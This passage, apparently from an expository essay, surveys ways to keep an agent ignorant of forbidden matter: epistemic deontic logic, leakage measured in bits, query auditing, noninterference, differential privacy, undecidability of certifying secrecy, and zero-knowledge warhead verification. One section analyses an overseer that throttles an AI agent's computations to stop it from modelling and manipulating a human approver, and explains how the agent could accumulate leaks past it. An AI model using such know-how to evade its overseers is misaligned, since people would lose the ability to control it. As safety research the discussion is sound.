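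The logic does not determine which table to release, so the Sender releases whichever is requested first. This may be a poor way to choose. The table *e* is useful for configuring a firewall or compiling statistics, but the Recipient can't have it if the Sender has already released *c* to somebody who hardly needed it. The policy's author can prevent this by forbidding *c* from the outset, but that decision depends on what the tables are for, which the ban on *v* does not express.

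A ban on knowing one part of something extends to the whole, while permission to know the whole extends to each part. For example, a person's address consists of a street, a number and a town. If the Recipient must not know the street, he must not know the address either, because the address includes the street. If he may know the address, he may also know the street. A ban on the address alone still lets him learn any two of the parts, and blocks only a message that would give him the third.

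An exception arises when a rule depends on what the Recipient already knows. In another of Aucher and colleagues' examples, some of the sites on a list may offer software that contains spyware. If the Recipient knows the list, he ought to know about the spyware too. The Sender may then send the list with a warning about the spyware, but not by itself, even though the list is part of the longer message.

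The designers of Yudkowsky's mathematician face the same choice. Here q is the fact that the digits of 333 add up to 9, and the connection is the general rule about digit sums. The mathematician needs the rule for other numbers, so it would have to avoid knowing the digits, even though anyone can see them. The axiom overstates the practical difficulty because it assumes that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows. If the logic treats the truths of arithmetic as holding in every possible world, then every agent automatically knows them, in ideal worlds as well as the actual one. A ban on knowing whether 333 is prime is then a contradiction, because it forbids knowledge that every agent must have.

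Real agents do not know all the consequences of what they know. Someone can look at a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes and have no practical way to find the primes. Someone can also store both of the server's tables and never join them. So a rule could in principle let an agent have the pieces but forbid combining them. This is reasonable if combining them takes long, deliberate work, as when an analyst has to match a million rows. It is much less reasonable for adding three digits, which a mathematician does at a glance.

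### Recognising what to avoid

An agent must be able to recognise something in order to avoid it. Suppose an AI system is reading a set of documents and has been ordered not to learn whether p.

1. For each document, it has to decide whether reading it is safe.
2. A document is unsafe if its contents, together with what the system already knows, would settle whether p.
3. To find that out for certain, the system has to consider the contents together with what it knows.
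4. If the document is unsafe, it has now learned whether p.

The derivation assumes that the system judges documents by their contents. It can often use other clues instead, such as a file name, a heading or the author's name. The lawyer can tell from the address line that a letter was not meant for her. But this works only if somebody has labelled the material accurately. A trial assessor who avoids the file marked "allocation" could still come across a remark in the nurse's notes about the new drug's side effects.

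An agent can also learn in advance what kinds of evidence bear on p. The householder's AI could learn that the electricity meter, the shopping and the noises all reveal something about the basement, and so avoid them. But if it knows how each of them depends on what is in the basement, it already has most of a model of the basement and lacks only the readings. This would make it especially effective at spying if it ever stopped obeying the rule. A cruder filter that discards everything remotely connected with the house would require less of this knowledge, but it would also discard much that the AI needs.

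Aucher and colleagues avoid the problem by having the Sender apply the rule about what the Recipient may know. The Sender already has all the facts, so it can work out what the Recipient would infer from a message and hold the message back if necessary. In a clinical trial, the person who keeps the allocation list and screens what reaches the assessor does the same job. This approach depends on somebody else being allowed to have the knowledge, so it doesn't help an agent that works alone, or one that must be ignorant because nobody should have the knowledge.

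The division of labour also depends on strong assumptions. The Sender is the Recipient's only source of information about the database, so the Sender can keep an exact account of what the Recipient knows. If the Recipient can also search the web, that account will be wrong. The paper leaves cases with more than two agents for future work. For instance, a patient may be allowed to know what is in her medical file, but only a doctor may send it to her. *Formalising privacy policies in social networks* (2017) covers a network of many users, each with a reasoning engine that infers new knowledge from old, and the network changes as events occur.

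Aucher and colleagues' basic algorithm checks a policy in time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, and they take this low complexity as a sign that real applications are feasible. But the size of the model depends on how many possible worlds it contains, and twenty unrelated yes-or-no facts allow more than a million. Listing every possibility soon becomes unmanageable for a database of any substantial size, let alone for what an AI system knows about the world.

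### The guard who ought to know about the robbery

The last difficulty concerns duties to know, but it also affects bans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* sets out a version of an argument that the logician Lennart Åqvist published in 1967. A robbery is under way at a bank, and Jones, the guard, ought to know that it is. Let r stand for "a robbery is under way".

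1. Jones ought to know that r: O(Kr).
2. Knowledge implies truth: Kr → r.
3. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory.
4. So a robbery ought to be under way: Or.

In terms of possible worlds, Jones knows about the robbery in every ideal world, so every ideal world contains a robbery. This contradicts the obvious truth that the bank ought to be free of robbers.

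A similar derivation starts from that obvious truth and produces a ban on knowledge. There ought to be no robbery. If there is none, Jones can't know that there is one. By the same principle about consequences, it ought to be that Jones doesn't know that there is a robbery. Standard deontic logic thus implies that nobody should know about any wrong, and a guard who avoided finding out about a robbery could claim that he was doing his duty. Any logic for stating what an agent must not know has to block this result.

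Aucher and colleagues block the paradox through the grammar of their formal language. Following the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, they distinguish statements of fact, such as "Freud cures Anna O", from things that a person can be obliged to do or bring about, such as "to cure Anna O". In their basic language, "ought" applies only to states of knowledge, so O(Kr) is a proper formula but the paradoxical conclusion, Or, can't be written.

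This is adequate for a privacy policy that covers only who may know what. But the language cannot express that there ought to be no robbery, either, and the ideal worlds in which Jones knows about the robbery still contain one, even though no formula can express that the robbery is obligatory. The appendix partly repairs this by adding ordinary duties, such as the duty to cure someone, as a separate class of expressions.

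In *Need to Know*, Hulstijn changes the guard's obligation from knowing that a robbery is under way to knowing whether one is. If Jones knows whether there is a robbery, it follows only that there is one or there isn't, and it is harmless to say that this ought to be so. Hulstijn recommends the resulting logic for access control policies, which often specify what a person in a given role needs to know. Replacing "that" with "whether" also stops an order from revealing the fact it protects.

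Replacing "knows that" with "knows whether" doesn't by itself capture what Jones ought to know now. Suppose we write "Jones knows whether r" as "Kr or K(not r)" and keep the rest of standard deontic logic. In every ideal world, there is no robbery and Jones knows whether there is one, so he knows that there is none. So Jones ought to know that no robbery is under way, even though one is. Hulstijn's treatment of questions is richer, since what counts as an answer depends on the context.

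It also violates the principle that if an agent ought to know p, then p must be true. The principle follows because nobody can know what is false or be obliged to do the impossible, but almost everyone had overlooked it, according to Li in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*. Adding it to a standard logic causes trouble if knowing something implies knowing that one knows it.

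1. By the principle, if Jones ought to know *that he knows* p, then he does know p.
2. Knowing p and knowing that one knows p are equivalent, so Jones ought to do the one exactly when he ought to do the other.
3. Therefore, if Jones ought to know p, he already knows p.

Nobody could then fail in a duty to know something. Li's solution builds on *On the Sick Father, the Repentant Sinner, and Other Problems*, where the philosopher Risto Hilpinen argues that paradoxes of this type come from confusion about how much of a sentence the "ought" governs. If knowledge is a true belief of a satisfactory kind, then "Jones ought to know that there is a robbery" means that there is a robbery and that Jones ought to believe there is, so the duty applies only to the belief.

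To express this, Li evaluates each statement against two worlds: the actual world, which determines whether p is true, and the ideal world under consideration, which determines what Jones believes. Jones then has a duty to know about the robbery only if it is real, but it does not have to happen in the ideal worlds. Li shows that his logic satisfies the principle without implying that Jones already knows everything he should. It also avoids the unwanted conclusion that, because there ought to be no robbery, Jones ought not to know about the one taking place.

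The repair has some odd features. Li defines knowledge simply as true belief, so a guard who guessed correctly would have done his duty. In his model of the bank case, the ideal world is one where there is no robbery but Jones believes there is. Under this definition, an agent forbidden to know p must not believe p if p is true, but can believe p without breaking the ban if p is false. An assessor who wrongly convinces herself that a patient had the new treatment would therefore comply with a ban on knowing that he had it, although her false belief could bias her rating as much as a true one would.

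## Measuring and limiting what leaks

An assessor who is 90% sure which treatment a patient received doesn't strictly know it, but her rating may be almost as biased as if she did. A rule that bans only knowledge doesn't cover her, so the organisers also need to measure leakage, which is how much permitted observations or computations reveal about the excluded matter, and decide how much to accept.

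### Counting in bits

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures uncertainty as entropy. If an agent gives a yes-or-no fact the probability p, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. A fact at even odds carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and a fact the agent is certain of carries none. At a probability of 0.6 the entropy is 0.97, so a clue that moves the agent from 0.5 to 0.6 removes only about 0.03 bits.

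The combined effect of several such clues is easier to calculate using odds. A clue that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If ten independent clues all point to yes, even odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.98. Together the clues remove 0.88 bits of uncertainty, about three times the 0.3 bits you would get by adding 0.03 for each clue.

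Ten clues of this quality will all agree less than 1% of the time. The most common result is a split of six to four, which leaves the agent's confidence at 0.69, and on average the ten remove about a quarter of a bit of uncertainty. But limiting what each step may reveal doesn't limit the total if the agent can keep collecting clues. Out of a hundred, about 60 will typically point the right way and 40 the wrong way, and the surplus of 20 makes the odds more than 3,000 to 1 in favor of the right answer.

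Entropy can also stay the same when an agent's beliefs change. Suppose an agent gives a fact a probability of 0.1 before reading a file and 0.9 afterward. The entropy is 0.47 bits both times, so by this measure the agent learned nothing from the file. *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, lists several alternatives, including the probability the agent gives to the true answer and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the new and old probabilities for each possibility. In this example, the divergence is about 2.5 bits.

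### Information gained by reasoning

Like standard epistemic logic, Shannon's measure has the weakness of treating an agent as if it already knew every consequence of what it knows. By this measure, an agent that factorises a 600-digit number gains 0 bits. Jago (2006) objects in *Imagine the Possibilities* that such consequences are often clearly informative to the person who derives them.

TsviBT's remedy is to measure information relative to a predictor with limited computing time. The predictor assigns probabilities to the outputs of computations it has not run, much as a person might guess at a long multiplication. It also has a store of known results, K. To find out how informative a computation X is about another computation Y, we compare the predictor's probabilities for Y before and after it learns that X gives the result x:

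P(Y | K) compared with P(Y | K ∪ {X = x})

The larger the change, the more X reveals about Y.

His example shows how this differs from Shannon's measure. X and Y are two difficult, unrelated computations that each output 0 or 1, and Z is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The predictor gives each possible output of X and Y a probability of 0.5. Under Shannon's measure, learning Y alone reveals nothing about Z, because X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a predictor that has to guess Z and already has Y can spend all its time on X. It might then give the correct value of Z a probability of 0.8, so Y was worth about 0.28 bits to it. The 0.8 is only an illustration. The whole measure depends on how good the predictor is, and TsviBT points out that it would need a quantitative theory of how to guess the results of computations.

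### Blocking computations that reveal too much

He considers using the measure for throttling, which means limiting how much an agent can find out about a forbidden subject by thinking. He doubts this would work, for reasons that apply to most attempts to put a numerical limit on leakage.

Suppose an AI agent is to devise a cure for cancer, and a person will approve or reject its plan. The designers don't want the agent to manipulate the person, so they try to keep it from predicting how the person will respond. Withholding data about the person is not enough, because an agent with enough computing power can infer a great deal from very little data. Cutting its computing power would make it useless for finding cures. The designers instead add an overseer, a program that predicts at least as well as the agent does. The overseer treats the person's responses as the output of a computation H.

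1. The agent asks to run a computation X.
2. The overseer works out how much the result x would reduce its own uncertainty about H.
3. If the reduction is within a limit ε, the agent may run X, and the result goes into the store K.
4. When K contains enough, the agent uses it to write a plan.

With "Ent" for entropy, the condition in step 3 is

Ent[P(H | K)] − Ent[P(H | K ∪ {X = x})] ≤ ε

When the overseer adds the new result to what is already in the store, its predictions about the person may become only slightly more precise.

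The argument for safety is that the overseer is a better predictor than the agent, so if the agent could predict the person well from the contents of K, the overseer could too. But the overseer has refused every computation that would have made its own predictions much better, so the agent can't predict the person well either.

This criterion addresses two problems that a list of forbidden topics cannot handle. It does not depend on what a quantity is called, so an AI forbidden to model a basement could not evade it by using an unlabelled substitute that played the same role. It also covers facts that are harmless alone but not together, because the overseer judges each new result together with everything already in the store.

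The argument fails because the "much better" condition limits each step and not the total. The designers could instead compare every new state of K with its initial state, which would limit the total information the agent could gain about the person. The agent would reach that limit quickly. A fast method of inverting matrices is unrelated to psychology, but it helps with many calculations, including predicting people. Anything that people have made or thought about is also evidence about them. If the limit were zero, the overseer would have to block nearly everything, and if it were higher, the agent would use up much of it on results that were never a threat.

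Completing the task also reveals information about the person. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate designs for a treatment, the person would approve exactly one of them, and the agent has no idea which. The agent's uncertainty about the person's choice is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and finding the right design removes all of it. Under a limit of 5 bits, the agent could narrow the field only to about 31 designs. The limit therefore restricts how useful the agent can be as directly as it restricts what the agent knows about the person. A search for plans the person would approve also covers manipulative plans, because the person would approve those too. This makes it hard for the designers to permit information about what the person would approve while forbidding information about how to manipulate the person.

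A measure of the agent's total uncertainty about a person's reply can also hide a leak about the part that matters. Suppose the reply is either yes, or no with one of eight equally likely objections. If yes and no are equally likely, the agent's uncertainty is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 bits. A computation then makes the agent 90% sure of a no, without indicating which objection the person will raise. The total rises to 0.47 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.17 bits, so the overseer would allow the computation, even though the agent's uncertainty about whether the person will approve has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47. The designers therefore have to choose exactly which question about the person to protect.

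A stored result can become informative later without changing. The overseer must have time to read K to judge what it reveals, so it needs more time as K grows. Suppose a stored result reveals something about the person only after an hour of further calculation. An overseer with a minute for each decision will rightly treat it as uninformative. Once K is so large that each decision takes an hour, the same result has become a leak, and the agent has already had it for a long time.

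More time causes another problem. An overseer that can compute H outright has no uncertainty about the person for a result to reduce, so the difference in step 3 is always 0 and the overseer approves everything. TsviBT describes the measure as relying on ignorance to detect connections between computations. The safety argument requires an overseer that predicts at least as well as the agent, but the measure works only if the overseer is still unsure about the person. It becomes harder to satisfy both requirements as the store grows.

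### Refusals that give the answer away

When the overseer refuses to run X, nothing goes into the store, but the agent learns that X is informative about the person. It also learns from an approval that X is not very informative. Over many requests, the agent can learn which computations bear on the forbidden subject.

Database researchers solved a version of this problem earlier. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the highest salary in a department, and an auditor program refuses any question that would expose an individual's entry. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, distinguishes two kinds of auditing. One checks a finished list of questions and answers, so it can only find breaches after the fact. The other decides about each question as it arrives, but its refusals can themselves reveal data.

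Suppose that a database has three entries, a, b and c. Somebody has asked for the largest of the three and received the answer 9:

max(a, b, c) = 9

Now the same person asks for max(a, b). If the true answer is 9, the auditor can give it without exposing c, which could be anything up to 9. If the true answer is lower, say 7, then neither a nor b is 9, so c must be, and answering would expose it. An auditor that answers in the first case and refuses in the second still exposes c, because an asker who knows this rule can infer from a refusal that the answer is below 9 and that c is therefore 9.

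*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed that the auditor should decide whether to refuse using only the new question, the past questions and the past answers, without looking at the data. The asker has the same information and could therefore simulate the auditor and predict each refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the example, the auditor considers every set of entries that fits max(a, b, c) = 9. For some of these sets, answering the new question would expose c, so the auditor refuses, whichever set is the real one. A press officer who declines to discuss whether anyone at all is a secret agent follows the same principle.

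The auditor also refuses when it could have answered. If no two entries are equal and each is equally likely to be the largest, the true answer is 9 two times out of three, and in those cases refusing protects nothing the auditor was meant to protect. Sums don't have this problem, because someone who knows a + b + c and asks for a + b will learn c by subtraction whatever the entries are. Even an auditor that refuses only when necessary will therefore refuse every time.

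A later proposal, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), has the auditor work out what each refusal reveals and use that when judging new questions. The auditor can then notice when two refusals together reveal something that neither reveals alone. This doesn't help when a single refusal reveals c immediately, as in the example, so the auditor must also avoid such refusals.

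An overseer of computations could use the same idea by deciding about X before anyone runs it. It could base the decision on an average that TsviBT suggests. The overseer works out how much it would learn about the person from each possible result of X, and weights these amounts by how likely it thinks each result is. The decision then depends only on K and the overseer's method of prediction, so it can't reveal the actual result.

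The idea transfers imperfectly for two reasons. First, an auditor can easily consider other possible databases, because salaries could have been different, but a computation has only one possible result. To consider other results, the overseer has to ask what the person would do if, for instance, 333 were prime, and a predictor might give no sensible answer. Second, a refusal is uninformative only to an asker who could have predicted it. The overseer is by assumption a better predictor than the agent, so its refusals can still reveal connections the agent would not have found alone.

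### Outputs that do not depend on the secret

Simulatable auditing deals with refusals. Computer security has a more general standard, noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For a program p that handles a single secret bit, the condition is

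Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1)

where Out(p, 0) is everything that p publishes when the secret is 0. To test it, we change the secret, keep everything else the same and compare the outputs. A program that publishes the secret fails. One that publishes the number 7 in either case passes.

The measured leak depends on what the observer can see. A program may publish 7 for both values of a secret but take a second longer when the secret is 1. An observer can then learn the secret by timing the program, but not from the output alone.

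Noninterference requires the output to be the same whatever the secret is. Any measure of leaked information is then 0, so there is no need to choose between measures. But many ordinary tasks can't meet this requirement. A cash machine has to respond differently to a right and a wrong PIN, so its response depends on the PIN. With 10,000 possible PINs, one wrong guess by a thief removes only about 0.00014 bits of uncertainty, too little to worry a bank. But a thief who is allowed enough guesses will find the PIN, so the bank limits the number of guesses.

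A blinded trial can't meet the standard either. If the treatment works, the healing that the assessor has to examine depends on the allocation, and the organisers can't remove that effect because it is what they are trying to measure.

In *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, Jamroga and Tabatabaei object more generally to the common view that information flow is secure only if nothing leaks, however harmless. They argue that the real purpose of secure information flow is to stop attackers from making a system behave incorrectly, and they compare two information flows by how much harm an adversary could do with each. For a task that requires ignorance, this means the limit on leaks depends on why the ignorance is required. A hint about the allocation is acceptable if it is too weak to affect an assessor's ratings, as is a fragment of a pathogen's genetic sequence if nobody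 could use it. Somebody has to predict the harm, though, which is often harder than counting the bits leaked.

### Adding noise

Shmatikov mentions noise as an alternative to refusing. An old survey technique shows how it works. A researcher who wants to know how many people have taken a certain drug asks each of them to toss a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A person who has taken the drug will say yes 75% of the time, and one who hasn't will say yes 25% of the time. Suppose 40% of a large sample say yes. Since half of them answered at random, the coins account for about 25 percentage points. The other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of people have taken the drug. The researcher has a good estimate of the total but only weak evidence about any individual.

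Differential privacy is a formal standard for such procedures. A procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in S

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. No output may be much more likely with one version of a person's record than with another. In the survey, a yes is three times as likely from someone who has taken the drug as from someone who hasn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. With ε = 0, each output would have to be equally likely with either version of the record, which is noninterference for procedures that involve chance.

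The factor e^ε limits how far any output can shift an observer's odds, so it covers the unlucky case in which every clue points the same way. A clue that moves an observer from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by 1.5, and ten such independent clues give the same 58 to 1 as before. Because the factors multiply, the values of ε add, so designers can fix a total in advance and divide it among the steps. To keep an observer who starts at even odds from going beyond 0.6 after ten answers, they must add enough noise that each answer alone could move him only from 0.5 to about 0.51. The throttling proposal lacked such a total limit. Noise also lets analysts reuse test data held in reserve.

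The definition sets an upper limit on leakage, and the actual leakage may be lower. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues) contrasts it with empirical auditing, which gives a lower limit because researchers attack a system and see how much they can find out. If the theory guarantees that no output can shift the odds by more than a factor of 3, and the best attack so far shifts them by a factor of 2, the true maximum is between 2 and 3. The paper presents such attacks for systems that protect the training data when a model answers questions, rather than during training. The attackers differ in how many questions they can ask and how much of the training data they can tamper with.

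Differential privacy protects information that depends on one person's record, so it is suitable when the excluded matter is information of that kind, and in few other cases. If the survey finds that most night-shift workers take the drug, anyone who knows that their neighbour works nights learns that he probably takes it, whether or not he took part. Similarly, an AI system trained with differential privacy could protect every individual's record and still learn an accurate general model of how people respond to persuasion. If that general model is the excluded matter, as it is for the agent with the human approver, differential privacy gives no protection.

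### Certifying that a program keeps a secret

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. The gatekeeper may approve or reject the program only on evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. The program must keep a secret, as defined by the noninterference condition above, Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1). Pérez-Acle proves that any checkable rulebook that certifies every program that meets this condition also certifies some that violate it. He also proves that a checkable rulebook can't identify every violator without condemning some programs that comply.

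Both halves rely on Alan Turing's discovery that no general procedure can predict whether a computation will ever stop. If a computation stops, anyone can confirm this by waiting. But no method can identify every computation that runs forever without sometimes misidentifying one that stops. We can build two programs from any computation C.

- Program u runs C and publishes the secret if C stops. It keeps the secret exactly when C runs forever. A rulebook that certified all the compliant programs, and only those, would therefore confirm every case in which C runs forever, which is impossible.
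- Program v publishes 0 straight away if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs C and publishes 0 only if C stops. If C stops, the output is 0 either way and v complies. If C runs forever, v publishes 0 for one secret and nothing for the other, so it breaks the rule. A rulebook that identified all the violations, and only those, would again confirm that C runs forever.

Many leaks are easy to prove. If a program publishes 0 for one secret and 1 for the other, two short runs expose it. Program v's leak can't be exposed this way because it leaks by never publishing, and no finite wait can distinguish a program that will never publish from one that is slow. Secrecy differs in this respect from a ban on a particular action, such as deleting a file. A gatekeeper can't certify every program that will never delete the file, but anyone watching a program that does delete it will eventually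 see the deletion.

Pérez-Acle assumes a programming language that can express any computation, unlimited running time and memory, and a single secret bit. The observer he assumes sees what the program publishes but not when, and can't tell whether a silent program has stopped. He states that his results apply to this kind of observer and not to every definition of noninterference. The results also concern certainty about every possible program, so they don't rule out a gatekeeper that is right about most programs.

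He also shows that adding the missing cases can't make an incomplete rulebook complete. For any rulebook that never certifies a leaking program, there is a program of about the same length that searches for its own certificate and publishes the secret if it finds one. The rulebook can't certify this program, because the program would then leak. The program therefore searches forever and publishes nothing, so it complies but is never certified. A longer rulebook could certify this program, but would fail to certify another compliant one.

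A time limit makes the question answerable. The gatekeeper runs the program once with each value of the secret, stops both runs after T steps and compares what they have published. TsviBT's overseer faces this time-limited version of the question, because TsviBT assumes that every computation comes with a stated running time. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this on every program. He constructs a program that runs the checker on its own code, then leaks the secret if the checker clears it and doesn't leak otherwise, so any verdict that arrives before the time is up is wrong. Every question about a real computer can be answered in this way because its memory is finite, but a program with m bits of memory can be in 2^m different states, and checking them all soon becomes infeasible as m grows.

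His simulations suggest that ordinary programs seldom cause such trouble. He generated 2.2 million random programs and tested each for a fixed number of steps. Among the programs whose true status he could establish, a test of 128 steps or more let no leaking program through. However long it ran, the test still rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs. The rejected programs publish the same endless sequence at different speeds depending on the secret, so whenever the test stops, one output is longer than the other. As Pérez-Acle acknowledges, random programs differ from the programs that AI agents write and from programs designed to get past a test.

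A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it is obliged to admit and excludes every program that leaks. A very crude list admits only programs that never publish anything. To measure how many compliant programs such a list leaves out, Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a simple type. The list included 35.3% of the compliant machines with three internal states, but only 10.9% of those with five. A list that admits any program that never reads the secret is usually more useful. Such a program can publish anything, and a gatekeeper can often confirm from the code that it has no instruction to read the secret.

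That last rule works because the secret in this model reaches the program through a single input and is unrelated to everything else. Some secrets, such as the contents of the householder's basement, affect many other things. A certificate that the program never reads such a secret would have to cover every permitted input that depends on the secret.

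## Checks that reveal only the answer

An agent that must not see certain material may still have to confirm something about it. An arms inspector must confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it is built, and an auditor may have to test an AI model that its owner will not show to anyone. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic method for such checks. One party (the prover) convinces another (the checker) that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

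### Two balls and a colour-blind checker

A colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him. A friend with normal sight claims that one is red and the other green, and he wants to be sure that they differ. She is willing to convince him of that, but not to tell him which is which.

1. He holds the balls behind his back, brings one out, shows it to her and puts it back.
2. He tosses a coin where she can't see it. If it lands heads, he brings out the other ball. If it lands tails, he brings out the same one again.
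3. She tells him whether he switched.

If the balls differ in colour, she is right every time. If they don't, she can't tell them apart either, so she has to guess and is right half the time. A cheat therefore has a (1/2)²⁰ chance of passing twenty rounds, or about one in a million. The man still doesn't know which ball is red, because her answers would be the same if the colours were the other way round.

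### What "learns nothing else" means

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, gave the idea an exact form. A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the procedure, the checker almost certainly accepts it.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can get an honest checker to accept it, except with a very small probability.
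- Zero knowledge: if the statement is true, no checker can get anything from the prover beyond that fact, even by breaking the rules.

It is difficult to say what "anything beyond that fact" covers. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with a simulator, a procedure that takes the true statement and, without help from the prover, writes records of conversations that never took place. Each record contains everything the checker sees, including his own coin tosses. The proof is zero-knowledge if the simulator runs in a reasonable time and no practical test can distinguish its records from real ones. The checker could then have written such a record himself, so he learned nothing from the real conversation that he couldn't have worked out alone.

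In the example, the man could toss a coin twenty times, write down "switched" or "not switched" each time, and put the matching answer next to it himself. If his friend is telling the truth, a real record looks exactly like this, so it would convince nobody else. It convinces the man only because he knows he kept the coin tosses secret.

Zero-knowledge requires a simulator for every possible checker, including one who cheats. Suppose the man has a third ball in his pocket, either red or green. He shows his friend one of the original balls and then the one from his pocket. If she replies that he didn't switch, he learns that the two have the same colour. He could not have written that reply himself, so the procedure is not zero-knowledge against this kind of cheating.

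Goldwasser and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same trick. A number is a square modulo x if some square number leaves the same remainder when divided by x. For example, 23 is a square modulo 77 because 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. If x is hundreds of digits long and nobody knows its factors, there is often no known quick way to tell whether a number is a square modulo x. In a simple proof that some number is not a square, the checker sends a series of disguised numbers and the prover says which of them are squares. A cheating checker can send 42 in place of a disguised number and learn from the reply whether 42 is a square modulo x.

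Their proof that a number *is* a square avoids this problem because the checker can choose only between two fixed questions. Suppose the prover wants to show that 23 is a square modulo 77 without revealing the root 10.

1. The prover picks a random number, say 13, and sends the remainder of its square. Since 169 = 2 × 77 + 15, this is 15.
2. The checker tosses a coin and asks for a root of 15 (heads) or a root of 15 × 23 (tails).
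3. For heads, the prover sends 13. For tails, the prover sends the remainder of 13 × 10, which is 53.
4. The checker squares the reply. For heads, 13² should leave 15, and it does. For tails, 53² = 2,809 and 15 × 23 = 345 should leave the same remainder, and both leave 37.

If 23 had no root, a prover could never answer both questions, because dividing one answer by the other would produce a root of 23. A cheat therefore has at least a 50% chance of failing each round. An honest prover must answer only one question per round and start each round with a new random number. Either answer alone, 13 or 53, is a random number, but a checker who had both could divide one by the other to get the root, 10.

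A simulator can write a perfect record without the root by choosing the question first. For tails, it picks 53 at random, finds that 53 squared leaves a remainder of 37, and calculates that the opening number must have been 15. If the checker it is imitating would have asked the other question, it discards the round and tries again, which a cheating prover can't do in a live conversation.

This method works for far more than squares. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. Roughly, NP covers every true statement with an ordinary proof that a computer can check quickly.

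The definition leaves two gaps for a task that requires ignorance. It protects only what the checker could not have worked out alone, so a zero-knowledge proof that 333 is not prime would not keep a mathematician from noticing that 3 divides it. The proof also always reveals that the statement is true, so a zero-knowledge proof that a particular exam answer is right reveals the answer. The statement must therefore not be excluded matter, or imply it when combined with what the checker already knows.

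### Confirming that a warhead is genuine

Arms-control agreements between the United States and Russia have limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors can count by their silos, submarines and bombers. If an agreement also covered warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement, inspectors would have to confirm that each object presented as a warhead was real. They can't simply examine it, because a warhead's design is secret and could help others build nuclear weapons.

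The usual proposal is an information barrier, a closed electronic system that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. The host, who owns the warheads, has to trust that the inspectors can't extract the measurements, and the inspectors have to trust that the host hasn't rigged the system to show green. Engineers have found it hard to build a system that both sides trust.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014 by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposed an alternative in which nobody measures the sensitive data, so there is nothing to hide. An earlier paper by the same three, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number.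 She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts their marbles to make sure that she hasn't cheated. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts those. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't tell how many came from each bag.

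In a warhead inspection, a source fires fast neutrons at the object, and detectors behind it count those that get through. The counts form a picture of the inside, much like an X-ray. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used detectors filled with a gel in which a neutron can turn a tiny droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay, so the host can expose a detector to neutrons before the inspection, and the bubbles formed during the inspection add to those already there.

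The host and the inspector first agree on a total, N_max, which is the count a detector would reach with no object in the way. For each detector, the host then privately prepares

preload = N_max − the count expected from a genuine item

Suppose that N_max is 1,200. With three detectors and invented counts, the result would be:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preload | 500 | 900 | 250 |
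| Added by a genuine item | 700 | 300 | 950 |
| Total for a genuine item | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Added by a fake | 700 | 450 | 950 |
| Total for a fake | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,200 |

The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine item gives a flat reading of 1,200, which she could have predicted before the inspection, so she learns nothing about the design.

Real counts vary by chance, and the variation must not reveal anything either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the host could preload exactly 500 bubbles, the total at detector 1 would have a variance of 700, and an inspector who repeated the measurement often enough could work out that the item had contributed 700. But the host also uses neutrons to produce the preload, so the preload has a variance of 500. The two variances add up to 1,200 at every detector, whatever the item looks like.

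A dishonest host could prepare preloads that fit a fake. To prevent this, the host presents one set of detectors for each item, including a reference item that the inspector trusts, and she decides at random which set goes with which item. With one reference item and one fake, she has a 50% chance of putting the fake's set behind the fake, which is the only way the host can avoid detection. If the measurements expose every mismatch, a cheating host goes undetected through five rounds about 3% of the time. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

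With n items in all, a cheating host's best chance of getting through one round is at most

1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

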